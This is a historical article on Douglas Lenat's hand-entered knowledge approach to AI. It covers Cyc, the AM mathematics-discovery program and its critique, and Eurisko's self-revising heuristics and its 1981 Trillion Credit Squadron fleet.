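# Cyc and Eurisko: Douglas Lenat's case for hand-entered knowledge, and the neural-network alternative

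## Rules of thumb, stored facts and trained networks

Cyc is a computer program that stores everyday knowledge as logical statements, such as that water is wet or that people who die stay dead. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) started the project in 1984 and worked on it until his death. Lenat believed that a machine could not learn much about the world until people had entered a large amount of knowledge by hand. Most AI research has since turned to neural networks, which acquire their knowledge from training data.

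Lenat came to artificial intelligence (AI) through a course at the University of Pennsylvania in 1971. He said in the profile *Doug Lenat* that the field attracted him partly because "researchers in the field didn't know what the hell they were doing". His 1976 Stanford dissertation described AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. In 1984 Lenat left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, where he founded Cyc. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), American technology companies had set up MCC two years earlier because they feared that Japanese firms would take over the computer market. In 1994 Cyc moved into its own company, Cycorp.

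AM and Eurisko made discoveries, but both programs stopped finding anything new and interesting unless Lenat intervened. He blamed the small amount of knowledge they had started with, so he turned to Cyc, for which people at first entered the knowledge by hand.

### Searching with rules of thumb

AM and Eurisko belong to a tradition that treats problems as searches. A person looking for the railway station in a strange town without a map faces such a search. If every corner offers three streets and the station is ten corners away, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes, and trying them one by one would take too long. A rule of thumb can reduce the number. Because railways keep to flat ground, the walker could decide never to take the street that climbs most steeply. This removes one street in three at every corner and leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes. A second rule, to prefer the street with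 more taxis, can settle which of the two remaining streets to try first. Either rule may be wrong. If the taxis lead to a depot, for example, the walker has to go back and try another route.

The search space is the full set of routes a search could take. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what is worth trying in a given situation, with no guarantee of success. Heuristic search uses heuristics to decide what to try next and what to skip.

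The rule about hills helps more as the distance grows, because each further corner doubles the work instead of tripling it. A machine a thousand times as fast gets through the 59,049 routes in a thousandth of the time, but each further corner still triples the work. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued against relying on parallel hardware for this reason, because more processors cut the time by a constant factor, whereas knowledge "may chip at the exponent". Ten years earlier, Lenat (1977), in *The Ubiquity of Discovery*, had attributed intelligence itself to very efficient searching, which people manage because each of them has a large body of informal heuristics.

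### Expert systems and the car with measles

Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author in 1987, had helped to build DENDRAL at Stanford in the 1960s. The program worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. It was an early expert system, a program that answers questions in one specialty by applying if-then rules obtained from experts. Lenat and Feigenbaum list how many candidate structures for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, remained as the program used each additional source of knowledge. The last column is calculated from their figures.

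| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| Heuristics for mass spectrograph readings | 1,284,792 | 11.5 times |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 | about a million times |

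The rules for one kind of laboratory measurement produced by far the largest proportional reduction in candidates, and the first principles of chemistry produced the smallest. Adding the knowledge in a different order might change these proportions, and the compound was a favourable case because many problems, but not all, ended with a single candidate. Still, it is easy to see why people who had worked on DENDRAL came to rate specific knowledge above general method.

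The best-known expert system in medicine was MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that in tests it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. MYCIN reached that level without any elaborate method of reasoning. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that in many useful specialties, between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules would bring a program up to the level of a typical practitioner.

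Getting the rules was slow because experts leave things out when they explain how they work. The builders would get a rough version running, wait for it to give a wrong answer, ask the expert what had gone wrong and add a rule. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat thought that perhaps twenty or thirty people in the world were good at this.

The other problem was brittleness, a term used by John McCarthy, who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. A brittle program is hard to extend beyond the scope its designers had in mind, and it usually gives no sign when it has reached its limits. In McCarthy's example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely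 die of diarrhoea long before that. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. Lenat described the same weakness in his talk, joking that if you ask MYCIN to help treat a broken bicycle, it will tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle has.

Lenat's favourite example was a car with measles. In the 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum write only that a program for diagnosing skin diseases "might decide" that an old car with red blotches on its paintwork had measles. Lenat's obituary in Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), presents the example as an event of the 1980s in which a program diagnosed his own Chevy. The earlier version is safer to repeat. The argument holds whether or not anyone ever entered the car's details, because a program whose every possible answer is a skin disease cannot give rust as the answer.

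Builders patched their systems by adding rules for cases that had gone wrong, and Lenat gives an example. Suppose a diagnostic program has the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a certain complaint and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. When a patient lies and the diagnosis is wrong, someone traces the error to the rule and adds an exception for matters a patient might lie about. Other exceptions follow. They have little to do with medicine and come from what everybody knows about people and conversation, which is why the expert never thought to mention them. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, concluded that brittleness and the labour of collecting rules both came from a lack of general knowledge, and that a large enough store of it would relieve both.

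### Written knowledge and trained weights

Such a store is a knowledge base: facts and rules in a form that a program can reason with. The part of the program that does the reasoning, by deriving new statements from the stored ones, is the inference engine. Stanford Magazine's 2002 profile of Lenat has a homely case that shows the division of labour. Suppose the knowledge base contains three entries:

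- George Bush is in Washington.
- Bush's foot is part of Bush.
- If a thing is in a place, its parts are in that place too.

A user asks where Bush's foot is. No entry gives the answer, so the engine looks for a rule whose conclusion would. It finds the rule about parts, checks the rule's conditions against the two facts and returns "Washington". The inference would fail if the foot had been amputated, so somebody has to enter that exception too. Working back from the question is called backward chaining, and MYCIN used this method. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet. Both procedures are simple, and a programmer can use the same engine for medicine or geology by swapping the knowledge base.

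A neural network is a long series of arithmetical steps and contains no entries of this sort. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The program multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, then repeats the process through several layers. The output is another set of numbers, such as a score for each skin disease on a list. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

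Training improves them by means of examples with known answers. The training program runs some photographs through the network and computes the error, E, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct diagnoses. It then works out, for every weight w, how E would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

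Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with fresh examples, often millions of times. People choose the data, the layout of the network and the way of measuring error, but no one writes a rule about red spots, and training doesn't produce one as a line that a person could read or correct. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, first to predict the next piece of text. The correct answer is whatever the writer put next, so nobody has to label the examples for this stage.

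Training alone does not solve the measles problem. A network trained only on photographs of skin, with only skin diseases as possible answers, will diagnose the car with a disease too. It needs cars among its training examples, just as the expert system needed entries about cars. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed the idea that size might help, putting "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they thought would not come true. In 2016, when Cycorp was bringing Cyc to market, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* called hard-coded rules "quite an old-fashioned approach" and attributed the rise of neural networks to better algorithms, more powerful hardware and huge amounts of training data.

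### The data-entry thesis

Lenat's position needs a short name, and "data-entry thesis" will do, though the phrase is not his. It is the view that a machine becomes intelligent mainly by being given enough knowledge, most of it written in by people at first. The view combines three claims:

1. Knowledge matters more than clever algorithms.
2. The knowledge must be explicit, in statements that a program can examine one by one.
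3. People must write most of it before a machine can learn the rest.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the evidence for the importance of knowledge was overwhelming. They were less confident in their guess that intelligence requires no sophisticated control method that researchers have yet to discover. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who had once questioned Cyc himself, disagreed. He told Stanford Magazine in 2002 that researchers should work on machines' ability to reason and manipulate facts. Lenat retorted that people who thought so suffered from physics envy and were hoping for a "Maxwell's equation of human thought" that would fit on a T-shirt. The DENDRAL figures are a stronger reply than this remark about his critics' motives, although they come from one narrow task.

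Lenat and Feigenbaum make a more guarded claim about explicitness in their 1987 paper. They say that "much" of the knowledge has to be explicit, and that compiled forms may be kept alongside it. They argue on practical grounds that when rules are separate objects, other rules can help to check, correct and extend them, and that the builders of a growing system can never be sure how it will use an old entry later.

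They claimed only "a moderate basis" for their plan of starting with hand-entered knowledge, then moving to reading and later to discovery. They called hand-crafting the fastest way to get knowledge into a program in the 1980s. The plan rested on the idea that learning builds on what a system already contains, so a nearly empty system learns slowly. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted automatic machine learning among the "free-lunch tactics" he had avoided until a stock of hand-written knowledge was in place.

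One can agree that knowledge matters most and still reject everything else in the thesis. Someone who trains a language model can believe that it needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but that this knowledge can be stored in the model's weights and come from text people wrote for each other, not for a machine. An intermediate approach would be a program that reads books and turns them into logical statements, which would keep the knowledge explicit and spare people most of the work of entering it by hand. Lenat expected Cyc to reach that stage.

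The record of the early expert systems does not settle which of these positions is right. DENDRAL and MYCIN did well because of explicit knowledge that people had supplied. Their success showed that hand-written rules could make a program competent in a specialty. Testing whether such rules were the only way would have required building a system that acquired comparable knowledge by other means.

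## AM: a program that looked for interesting mathematics, 1974–1984

DENDRAL and MYCIN began each session with a user's question, but Lenat wanted a program that would choose its own questions. His previous program, PUP6, wrote other computer programs by simulating a discussion among about a hundred specialists. Untrained people could not use it because it could process almost no English, and it produced little beyond the one kind of program he had designed it to write. Elementary mathematics avoided both problems because it needs few words and can be explored without a fixed goal. In *AM* (1976), Lenat dates the idea to the autumn of 1974 and the coding to the following summer.

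AM started with 115 concepts, most of them from finite set theory, and about 250 heuristics. Lenat chose concepts that he thought a four-year-old would have, such as collections, equality and joining two collections. He left out numbers and proof. The heuristics, however, were those of an adult mathematician.

### Concepts and the agenda

Each concept was a record with about 25 possible slots, which Lenat calls facets in his thesis. Most slots were empty at the start. The table shows part of his simplified record for prime numbers as it might look late in a run.

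| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A number with exactly two divisors |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Near misses | 0, 1 |
| Generalizations | Numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
| Specializations | Odd primes; pairs of primes that differ by two |
| Conjectures | Unique factorization; Goldbach's conjecture |
| Worth | 800 (out of 1,000) |

AM's work consisted of filling in slots like these and checking the entries. A couple of hundred concepts with up to twenty blank slots each would give about 4,000 possible jobs, and one job took ten or twenty seconds of processor time. AM therefore considered only jobs that some heuristic had proposed for a stated reason. It kept them on an agenda, ranked by worth, and went through the same cycle again and again:

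1. Take the task with the highest worth, for example "fill in examples of primes".
2. Find the heuristics that apply. Lenat had attached each heuristic to the most general concept for which it made sense, so AM starts from the concept in hand and works upward. For a task about addition, it comes to the heuristics for operations before those for concepts in general.
3. Run the heuristics whose conditions hold, with the most specific first. Each can fill in or change a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda.
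4. Stop when the task has used up its share of time or memory, and go back to the agenda.

Lenat gives a simple heuristic for each kind of action. To fill in examples of X, where X is a kind of Y, AM looks through the known examples of Y. If some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of another, AM creates a concept for the things that are both. If AM has found very few examples of a concept, it adds the task of generalizing that concept, because a slightly looser one might be more interesting.

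A heuristic that proposed a task also rated its reason for doing so, on a scale up to 1,000. AM combined the ratings, R₁, R₂ and so on, with fixed or current values for the type of action (A), the slot (S) and the concept (C):

worth of task = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3S + 0.5C)

The first factor could not exceed 1. Suppose four heuristics propose checking the examples of primes, with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. Checking has a value of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, which makes the bracket 630. Multiplying the two gives the task a worth of about 408. AM divided this number by ten to set the time limit, about 41 seconds.

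Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess, and his experiments suggest that its details did not matter much, but that AM needed some sensible way to order its tasks. When he started every concept with a worth of 200, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. In a harsher test, he also kept every task on the agenda, however low its worth, and had AM choose among them at random. Progress then slowed at least a hundredfold.

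### From sets to primes

The thesis lists the 256 tasks in what Lenat considered perhaps the best run overall. The path to prime numbers took up a little over half of them.

AM first generated examples of sets and similar structures and tried out its operations on them. At task 41 it looked for examples of equality. Two structures picked at random are seldom equal; in an illustration with lists, only two of 244 random pairs matched. AM had a heuristic for generalizing conditions that are rarely true, so at task 42 it produced several looser versions of equality, including "same size".

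The next heuristic looked for a standard form, a way of rewriting things so that the looser relation holds between two of them exactly when their rewritten versions are equal. For size, AM worked with bags, which are unordered collections that may contain repeats, and replaced every element with the symbol T. The bags (A B C) and (X Y Y) both become (T T T). At task 44 AM defined the set of all bags of T's, and the user renamed it "Numbers".

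AM arrived at arithmetic by analogy. Another of its heuristics was that operations for one kind of thing are also worth trying on its standard form. Joining two bags of T's is addition, since (T T) and (T T T) make (T T T T T). Removing one bag's contents from another is subtraction.

AM could find examples of an operation by running it on valid inputs. One of the starting concepts was an operation for making other operations, so its examples were new operations. One of these, at task 57, replaced each element of one bag with the whole of a second bag and then joined the pieces. With (T T) and (T T T), this gives two groups of three T's, or six in all, so AM had defined multiplication. It later arrived at the same operation by repeated addition, and coincidences of this kind raised the worth of multiplication.

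Another heuristic was to examine the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 18, the bags are (18), (2 9), (3 6) and (2 3 3). At task 144, AM combined this inverse with joining collections, because the bags it returned were suitable inputs for joining. Joining the four bags and dropping repeats leaves 2, 3, 6, 9 and 18, which together with 1 are the divisors of 18.

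Under the last heuristic, if an operation sometimes gave an extreme or otherwise distinctive result, AM created a concept for the inputs that produced it. The divisors of a number form a set, and AM already had concepts for sets with zero, one, two and three elements. At task 149 it therefore created concepts for numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. No number has zero divisors, only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with two divisors are the primes. Two is hardly an extreme number of divisors, and it counted as distinctive only because AM had earlier defined a concept for sets of two.

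AM still had no evidence that primes were interesting. In a shorter session printed in the thesis, it gave them a worth of only 100 at first. The evidence came from the numbers with three divisors. AM took one of them, 49, and found that it was also an odd number and a perfect square. It tested both properties on the other ten such numbers it had found, and only "perfect square" held for all of them. It then took their square roots, and every root had exactly two divisors. Because of this link, AM raised the worth of the numbers with two divisors to 600, and the user told it to call them "Primes".

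Lenat writes that AM received no help from the user during its best run, but the list of tasks shows that the user did help in one way. AM had slow methods for finding square roots, inverting multiplication and listing divisors, and the user gave it faster ones. AM had already defined these operations, so the user did not supply the ideas. But the heuristics that followed needed plenty of examples, and the faster methods produced them.

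### What AM found

Once it had the concept of primes, AM restricted the inverse of multiplication to bags of primes. Every number it tried had exactly one such bag, apart from the boundary cases 0 and 1. AM was applying a heuristic that tests whether an unexpected property of one result holds for all of them. It had arrived at the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It treated addition similarly and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742.

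AM could not prove anything. In the printed session, it proposed Goldbach's conjecture when it had only 18 examples of numbers that are sums of two primes. It also predicted that unique factorization would be very useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". Lenat traces this judgement to one of AM's few meta-heuristics. When AM defined primes through divisors, this rule added a note that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division were likely to be natural and useful, but the note did not include addition, the operation in Goldbach's conjecture.

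A typical run went through about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time and ended when memory ran out. By then AM had some 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of effort. AM defined exponentiation but found nothing interesting about it, and it never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, so it could not get much further in number theory. Its work also got worse as it moved away from the starting concepts, an early case of the exhaustion that Lenat later tried to fix.

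Lenat acknowledged that AM discovered no new mathematics purely on its own, but two of its ideas surprised him. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. Twelve is an example, with six divisors, because no smaller number has more than four. AM factored these numbers into primes and found a regularity, and Lenat developed a small theory about them. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and noticed the same regularity. According to Lenat, Ramanujan's results overlapped only partly with those that he and AM obtained. Any new results among the rest were the joint work of Lenat and AM.

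The other surprise came from an experiment in plane geometry. Lenat gave AM concepts such as point, line, angle and triangle, but no new heuristics. It derived congruent and similar triangles, and it found a use for Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (0 and 1 are also allowed). This follows almost at once from the conjecture, because every angle is within one degree of an even number of degrees. Lenat counted the result as new knowledge but admitted that it was "esoteric at best". The experiment is better evidence that AM's heuristics, written with sets and operations in mind, could produce sensible work in another branch of mathematics.

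### Definitions as short programs

AM could make new concepts out of old ones because it stored definitions as short programs in Lisp. A Lisp program is a nested list, and lists are the language's ordinary form of data, so AM could take a definition apart, change a piece and run the result.

A small change to the definition of equality could produce the concept of "same size". A Lisp-style definition might say that two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. Deleting the condition about first elements leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, while deleting the condition about the rest instead leaves a test of whether they begin with the same element. The best run includes both concepts among its generalizations of equality, along with some that Lenat called losers.

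He describes another edit in detail. Suppose AM wants to test whether a set C is the union of A and B, the set of everything that is in either. One definition works as follows:

1. If A is empty, check whether B equals C.
2. Otherwise, move one element from A to B and start again.

Replacing "equals" in the first line with "has the same length as" turns union into addition. If A and B have no elements in common, the program now checks whether their sizes add up to the size of C.

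Other edits are just as short. One heuristic takes an operation on two things and uses the same thing for both, so addition becomes doubling and multiplication becomes squaring. The same edit can also produce nothing new, since the union of a set with itself is the same set. AM tried its new operations on examples and rated the unproductive ones as less interesting, so it could tolerate many failures.

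### Ritchie and Hanna's critique, and the reply

AM made Lenat's reputation and won him the 1977 Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as a case study of a wider fault in the field. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained, which left others with no stable base for further work. AM's own techniques, in their view, were obscure.

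Lenat had read the critique well before it was published. In a draft response from October 1982, he strongly agreed with its moral and wished only that the critics had dissected someone else's program (Lenat, 1982). He also admitted that looking over the old code sent shivers down his spine. He wrote the published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, with John Seely Brown, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It came out in the same 1984 journal issue as the critique.

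The first dispute was over the control structure. In the thesis, Lenat describes how AM repeatedly takes the top task and tries to carry it out, and then adds, "This is the whole control structure!" Ritchie and Hanna doubted this because some rules in the thesis did not fit such a simple scheme. Some had conditions that depended on what had already happened during the task, such as "after trying to" do something. Lenat explained in the draft that AM ran the rules for each task in order and then ran them a second time, with a detailed record of what it had tried. When the worth of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold, AM also ran every rule for suggesting new tasks. He maintained that he had reported the control structure correctly and that the complications were in the rules.

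That defence only partly succeeds. The four-step cycle is a fair outline of the program, and nothing in the exchange points to a hidden procedure that made the discoveries. But a second pass through the rules and a trigger for new suggestions are both matters of control, and anyone rebuilding AM would need to know about them. In the draft, Lenat also revises the number of rules in the code to about 150. The thesis had listed 242 as independent heuristics, but he had often written several of them as one large block.

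Ritchie and Hanna's complaint about vagueness is better supported. Some rules in the thesis depend on whether two expressions are "structurally similar", but the thesis does not define similarity. Lenat and Brown conceded that it had never explained precisely how AM tested for such things. They said that most of the gaps came from translating code into brief English, and that the missing code was quite trivial.

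Even where the thesis gives a number, a reader can't always check the claim about it. Lenat set the threshold for "rarely true" at 5 per cent and says that changing it to 1 or 25 per cent made virtually no difference, but the section he cites for this describes a different experiment.

The critics also questioned the user's influence on AM. One rule raised the worth of any task about a concept that the user had recently mentioned, so the user who typed "Primes" may have raised the priority of that concept as well as naming it. The printed record doesn't show how much difference this made.

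Lenat and Brown rejected some of the criticisms as misreadings. They accepted others, including that the thesis contradicts itself on whether slots had slots of their own. They said that the program had been changing daily while Lenat wrote the thesis, and that he had repeatedly altered how it stored concepts to save memory. These changes explain the contradictions, but they also mean that the thesis did not describe one fixed version of AM.

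They also admitted that Lenat should have provided the code. The charge that other researchers could not reproduce AM from its published description therefore stands, although some readers could have copied the program itself. As the programmer White_Flame notes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the thesis told readers which files to copy if they wanted to "steal AM". Only people with access to the right computer at Stanford could do so. The code survived in archived files that came to light in 2023 and in a printout from December 1975, which Stanford's library lists as Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975), but critics in 1984 had no published copy.

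More importantly, the reply offered a new explanation of why AM had worked. The thesis had given most of the credit to the heuristics. Lenat and Brown now argued that the fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics explained much of AM's success. Lisp is built from lists and functions, and so is the mathematics that AM explored. If a program combines two functions, swaps one function for another or removes a step from a repeated procedure, the result has a good chance of being mathematically meaningful. They accepted that any program generating enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could interpret as mathematical concepts. Lenat had already written in the 1982 draft that making and testing tiny Lisp programs was "a fundamental source of power in AM".

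Lenat and Brown said that simple tests for similarity or rarity worked only because the representation suited the subject, so the tests contained a lot of mathematical knowledge. If so, the vagueness is more serious, because the code that Lenat had left out as trivial was part of the explanation.

None of the experiments in Lenat's thesis can show how much of AM's results was due to the heuristics and how much to Lisp. Lenat had varied the worths, the order of the tasks and the starting concepts. When he removed equality, AM never reached numbers. He had postponed any systematic removal of heuristics until the program was further developed, and even in the runs with random choice, heuristics still proposed every task. A direct test would have compared AM with a program that made the same edits to Lisp definitions without the heuristics' guidance. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich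 later wrote on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that AM was a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. That is a little harsh given the thesis experiments, but the 1984 reply gave a plausible cause without a test of it.

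## Eurisko: a program that revised its own rules of thumb, 1976–1983

AM could create concepts but not heuristics, so it had to apply rules that Lenat had written for sets to numbers, where they often gave poor guidance. By the time Stanford accepted his thesis in 1976, he was already working on a successor, Eurisko (Greek for "I discover"), that would write its own heuristics. He planned to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore, alongside sets and numbers, so that the rules for improving concepts would also improve the rules themselves.

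For several years the results were terrible, as Lenat admits in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the project. AM's Lisp definitions had been short enough to survive small changes, but a heuristic had only two working parts, a condition and an action, and each was a block of Lisp that might fill more than a page. A random change to a program that long usually breaks it.

### A heuristic with slots

As a remedy, Lenat split the blocks into smaller pieces. With two graduate students, Russ Greiner and Greg Harris, he built a language called RLL-1 (Representation Language Language), in which a heuristic is a concept like any other, with its condition and action divided among dozens of slots. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

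The table shows part of Lenat's record for one heuristic, the rule that had led AM from equality to "same size". The rule deals with predicates, which are tests that come out true or false.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | If a predicate is rarely true, then create generalizations of it |
| If just finished a task dealing with | A predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P is true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
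| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Then add task to agenda | Fill in the generalizations of P |
| Then conjecture | P is less interesting than expected; its generalizations may be better |
| Then modify slots | Worth of P down 10%, of its specializations down 50%, of its generalizations up 20% |
| Good example | Set equality becomes "same length" |
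| Bad example | Set equality becomes "same first element" |
| Specializations | Generalize a rarely true set predicate |
| Average running time | 9.4 seconds |
| Worth | 600 |

AM could apply such a rule but not change it. In Eurisko, another heuristic can change the rule itself, for instance by replacing "a predicate P" with "a set predicate P" and leaving the other slots alone. This produces a narrower rule that still runs, and the record lists a similar one among the specializations.

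Eurisko could apply some rules to themselves. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe a rule to look for special cases of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The rule itself fitted that description, so Eurisko applied it to itself and got several narrower versions, including a useful one for things that usually waste time.

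Many such changes were mistakes. Eurisko once generalized a successful heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to OR. The new version passed the quick first test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the old one. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the error. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a condition, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well the rule worked. After this trial, it kept the rule against replacing AND with OR.

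Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot. Many heuristics tested whether the current task was to simulate a certain kind of thing. Eurisko turned this test into a slot, IfSimulating, which reduced a line of code in each rule to a single term such as PhysicalDevice. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. It could even edit its procedure for choosing tasks, which was itself a concept, although Lenat concedes that these edits always produced bugs.

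Each concept had a slot for its creator's name. At first these slots all held Lenat's name, but Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that more and more of them came to hold the name of a heuristic. If heuristic A created heuristic B and B's worth later rose, A's worth rose too, and Eurisko used A more readily. This was a sensible way to reward good rules, but it also let some rules gain worth they didn't deserve.

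### Designing a fleet

In June 1981 Lenat gave Eurisko its best-known task, designing a fleet for a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron. In this version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, which competes against other players' fleets. The game's publisher, Game Designers' Workshop of Illinois, was to hold the tournament at the Origins games convention in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend. Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game and didn't think he had even watched anyone play.

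The rules filled about 200 pages. A player had to choose values for about 50 parameters for each ship, such as its armour, engines, fuel, computer and weapons. If each parameter had ten possible values, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible ships, too many for anyone to try. The publisher's designers had looked for the best fleet with linear programming, a standard mathematical method for dividing up a budget, and arrived at about twenty enormous ships. Most players came to a similar conclusion.

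Lenat typed in 146 concepts, from Armor and Fleet to MesonGun, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko then made changes to the fleet, discarded any that broke the game's rules, and fought the new version against the old in simulation. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Afterwards the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules of thumb, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets to test them separately. For example, if the winner had more ships and thicker armour, one new fleet would have only the extra ships and another only the extra armour.

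The changes were random at first, but it soon became clear that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because a ship could carry enough armour to make them harmless. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. By the time Lenat wrote up the project, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of processor time on fleets. Lenat looked through the results every morning, threw out rules he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He later gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko the rest.

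The most general rule Eurisko found, the "nearly extreme" heuristic, was to choose a value close to the limit but not quite at it in almost all fleet-design decisions. The final fleet had 96 ships when 100 were allowed, and its main class had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. The advantage is clearest with the minor weapons. Most of the ships carried just one laser, which did little good in combat, but under the game's damage rules one was enough to absorb a hit that might have disabled something more useful.

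### The 1981 tournament

The publisher's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, printed the fleet's full design. Munn, Clark and colleagues pointed this out in *HG Starships*, on a players' mailing list in 1995. The figures below come from the copy collins355 posted on a forum in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. The last column draws on Lenat's descriptions and the players' reading of the design codes.

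| Class | Ships | Tons each | Price each (billion credits) | Agility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 13.0 | 2 | Main line: heavy armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 17.6 | 4 | Armed tankers, to meet the refuelling rule |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 22.3 | 0 | One large meson gun each, for use against big ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 27.8 | 0 | One large particle accelerator each, for use against small, agile ships |
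| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 6 | Almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 | Unclear |

At these prices the fleet would cost 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. It was legal apparently because ships built in series cost a fifth less than the list price. The designs in a later players' thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, include this discount, which brings the total down to about 0.98 trillion. The Eurisko class was also cheap for its size because its hull was a hollowed-out asteroid.

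Lenat describes how a typical battle went. In the first exchange of fire, an opponent with twenty ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's and lost 5. The second exchange left 70 ships against 11, and after two more it was 46 against 1. A player called Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, explained the result by Lanchester's law, a simple model of attrition. If A and B are the numbers of ships on the two sides, and a and b are the numbers of enemy ships that each of them sinks per round, then

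dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

In this model, side A wins if aA² is greater than bB². The number of ships is squared because an extra ship both adds to the fire and gives the enemy one more target to get through. In Lenat's first exchange, each big ship sank 0.75 of a ship and each of Eurisko's sank 0.052, so a big ship had about fourteen times the firepower of a small one. But Eurisko had 96 ships against 20, which gives its fleet 0.052 × 96², or about 480, against 0.75 × 20², or 300. The rates changed in later rounds, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a fleet could lose three ships for every one it sank and still win comfortably.

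The small missiles also wore down the enemy's large guns. In the thread on the 1981 tournament, players tried to design a fleet that would beat Eurisko's and worked out the odds from the game's tables. One player proposed ten big ships, each with the largest meson gun available, but concluded that they would lose. They would destroy about three Eurisko-class ships in the first round, but in return each big ship would face about 400 missile batteries and take about 22 hits on its weapons, including four on the main gun.

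Opponents could do such sums at the table. The second opponent calculated the likely outcome and resigned without firing a shot, and the next few gave up in their first or second round of combat. Most battles in the tournament lasted two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's ended in minutes.

In the final, however, Lenat's opponent had designed a similar fleet, with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility, though Lenat calls it less extreme than his own. Lenat won with the ship that could not be hit. Under the 1981 rules, a player could withdraw damaged ships and repair them while others held the line. Lenat explained to his opponent that if he were losing, he would leave only the unhittable ship in front, repair everything else and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent had no such ship and nothing that could destroy one, so he surrendered.

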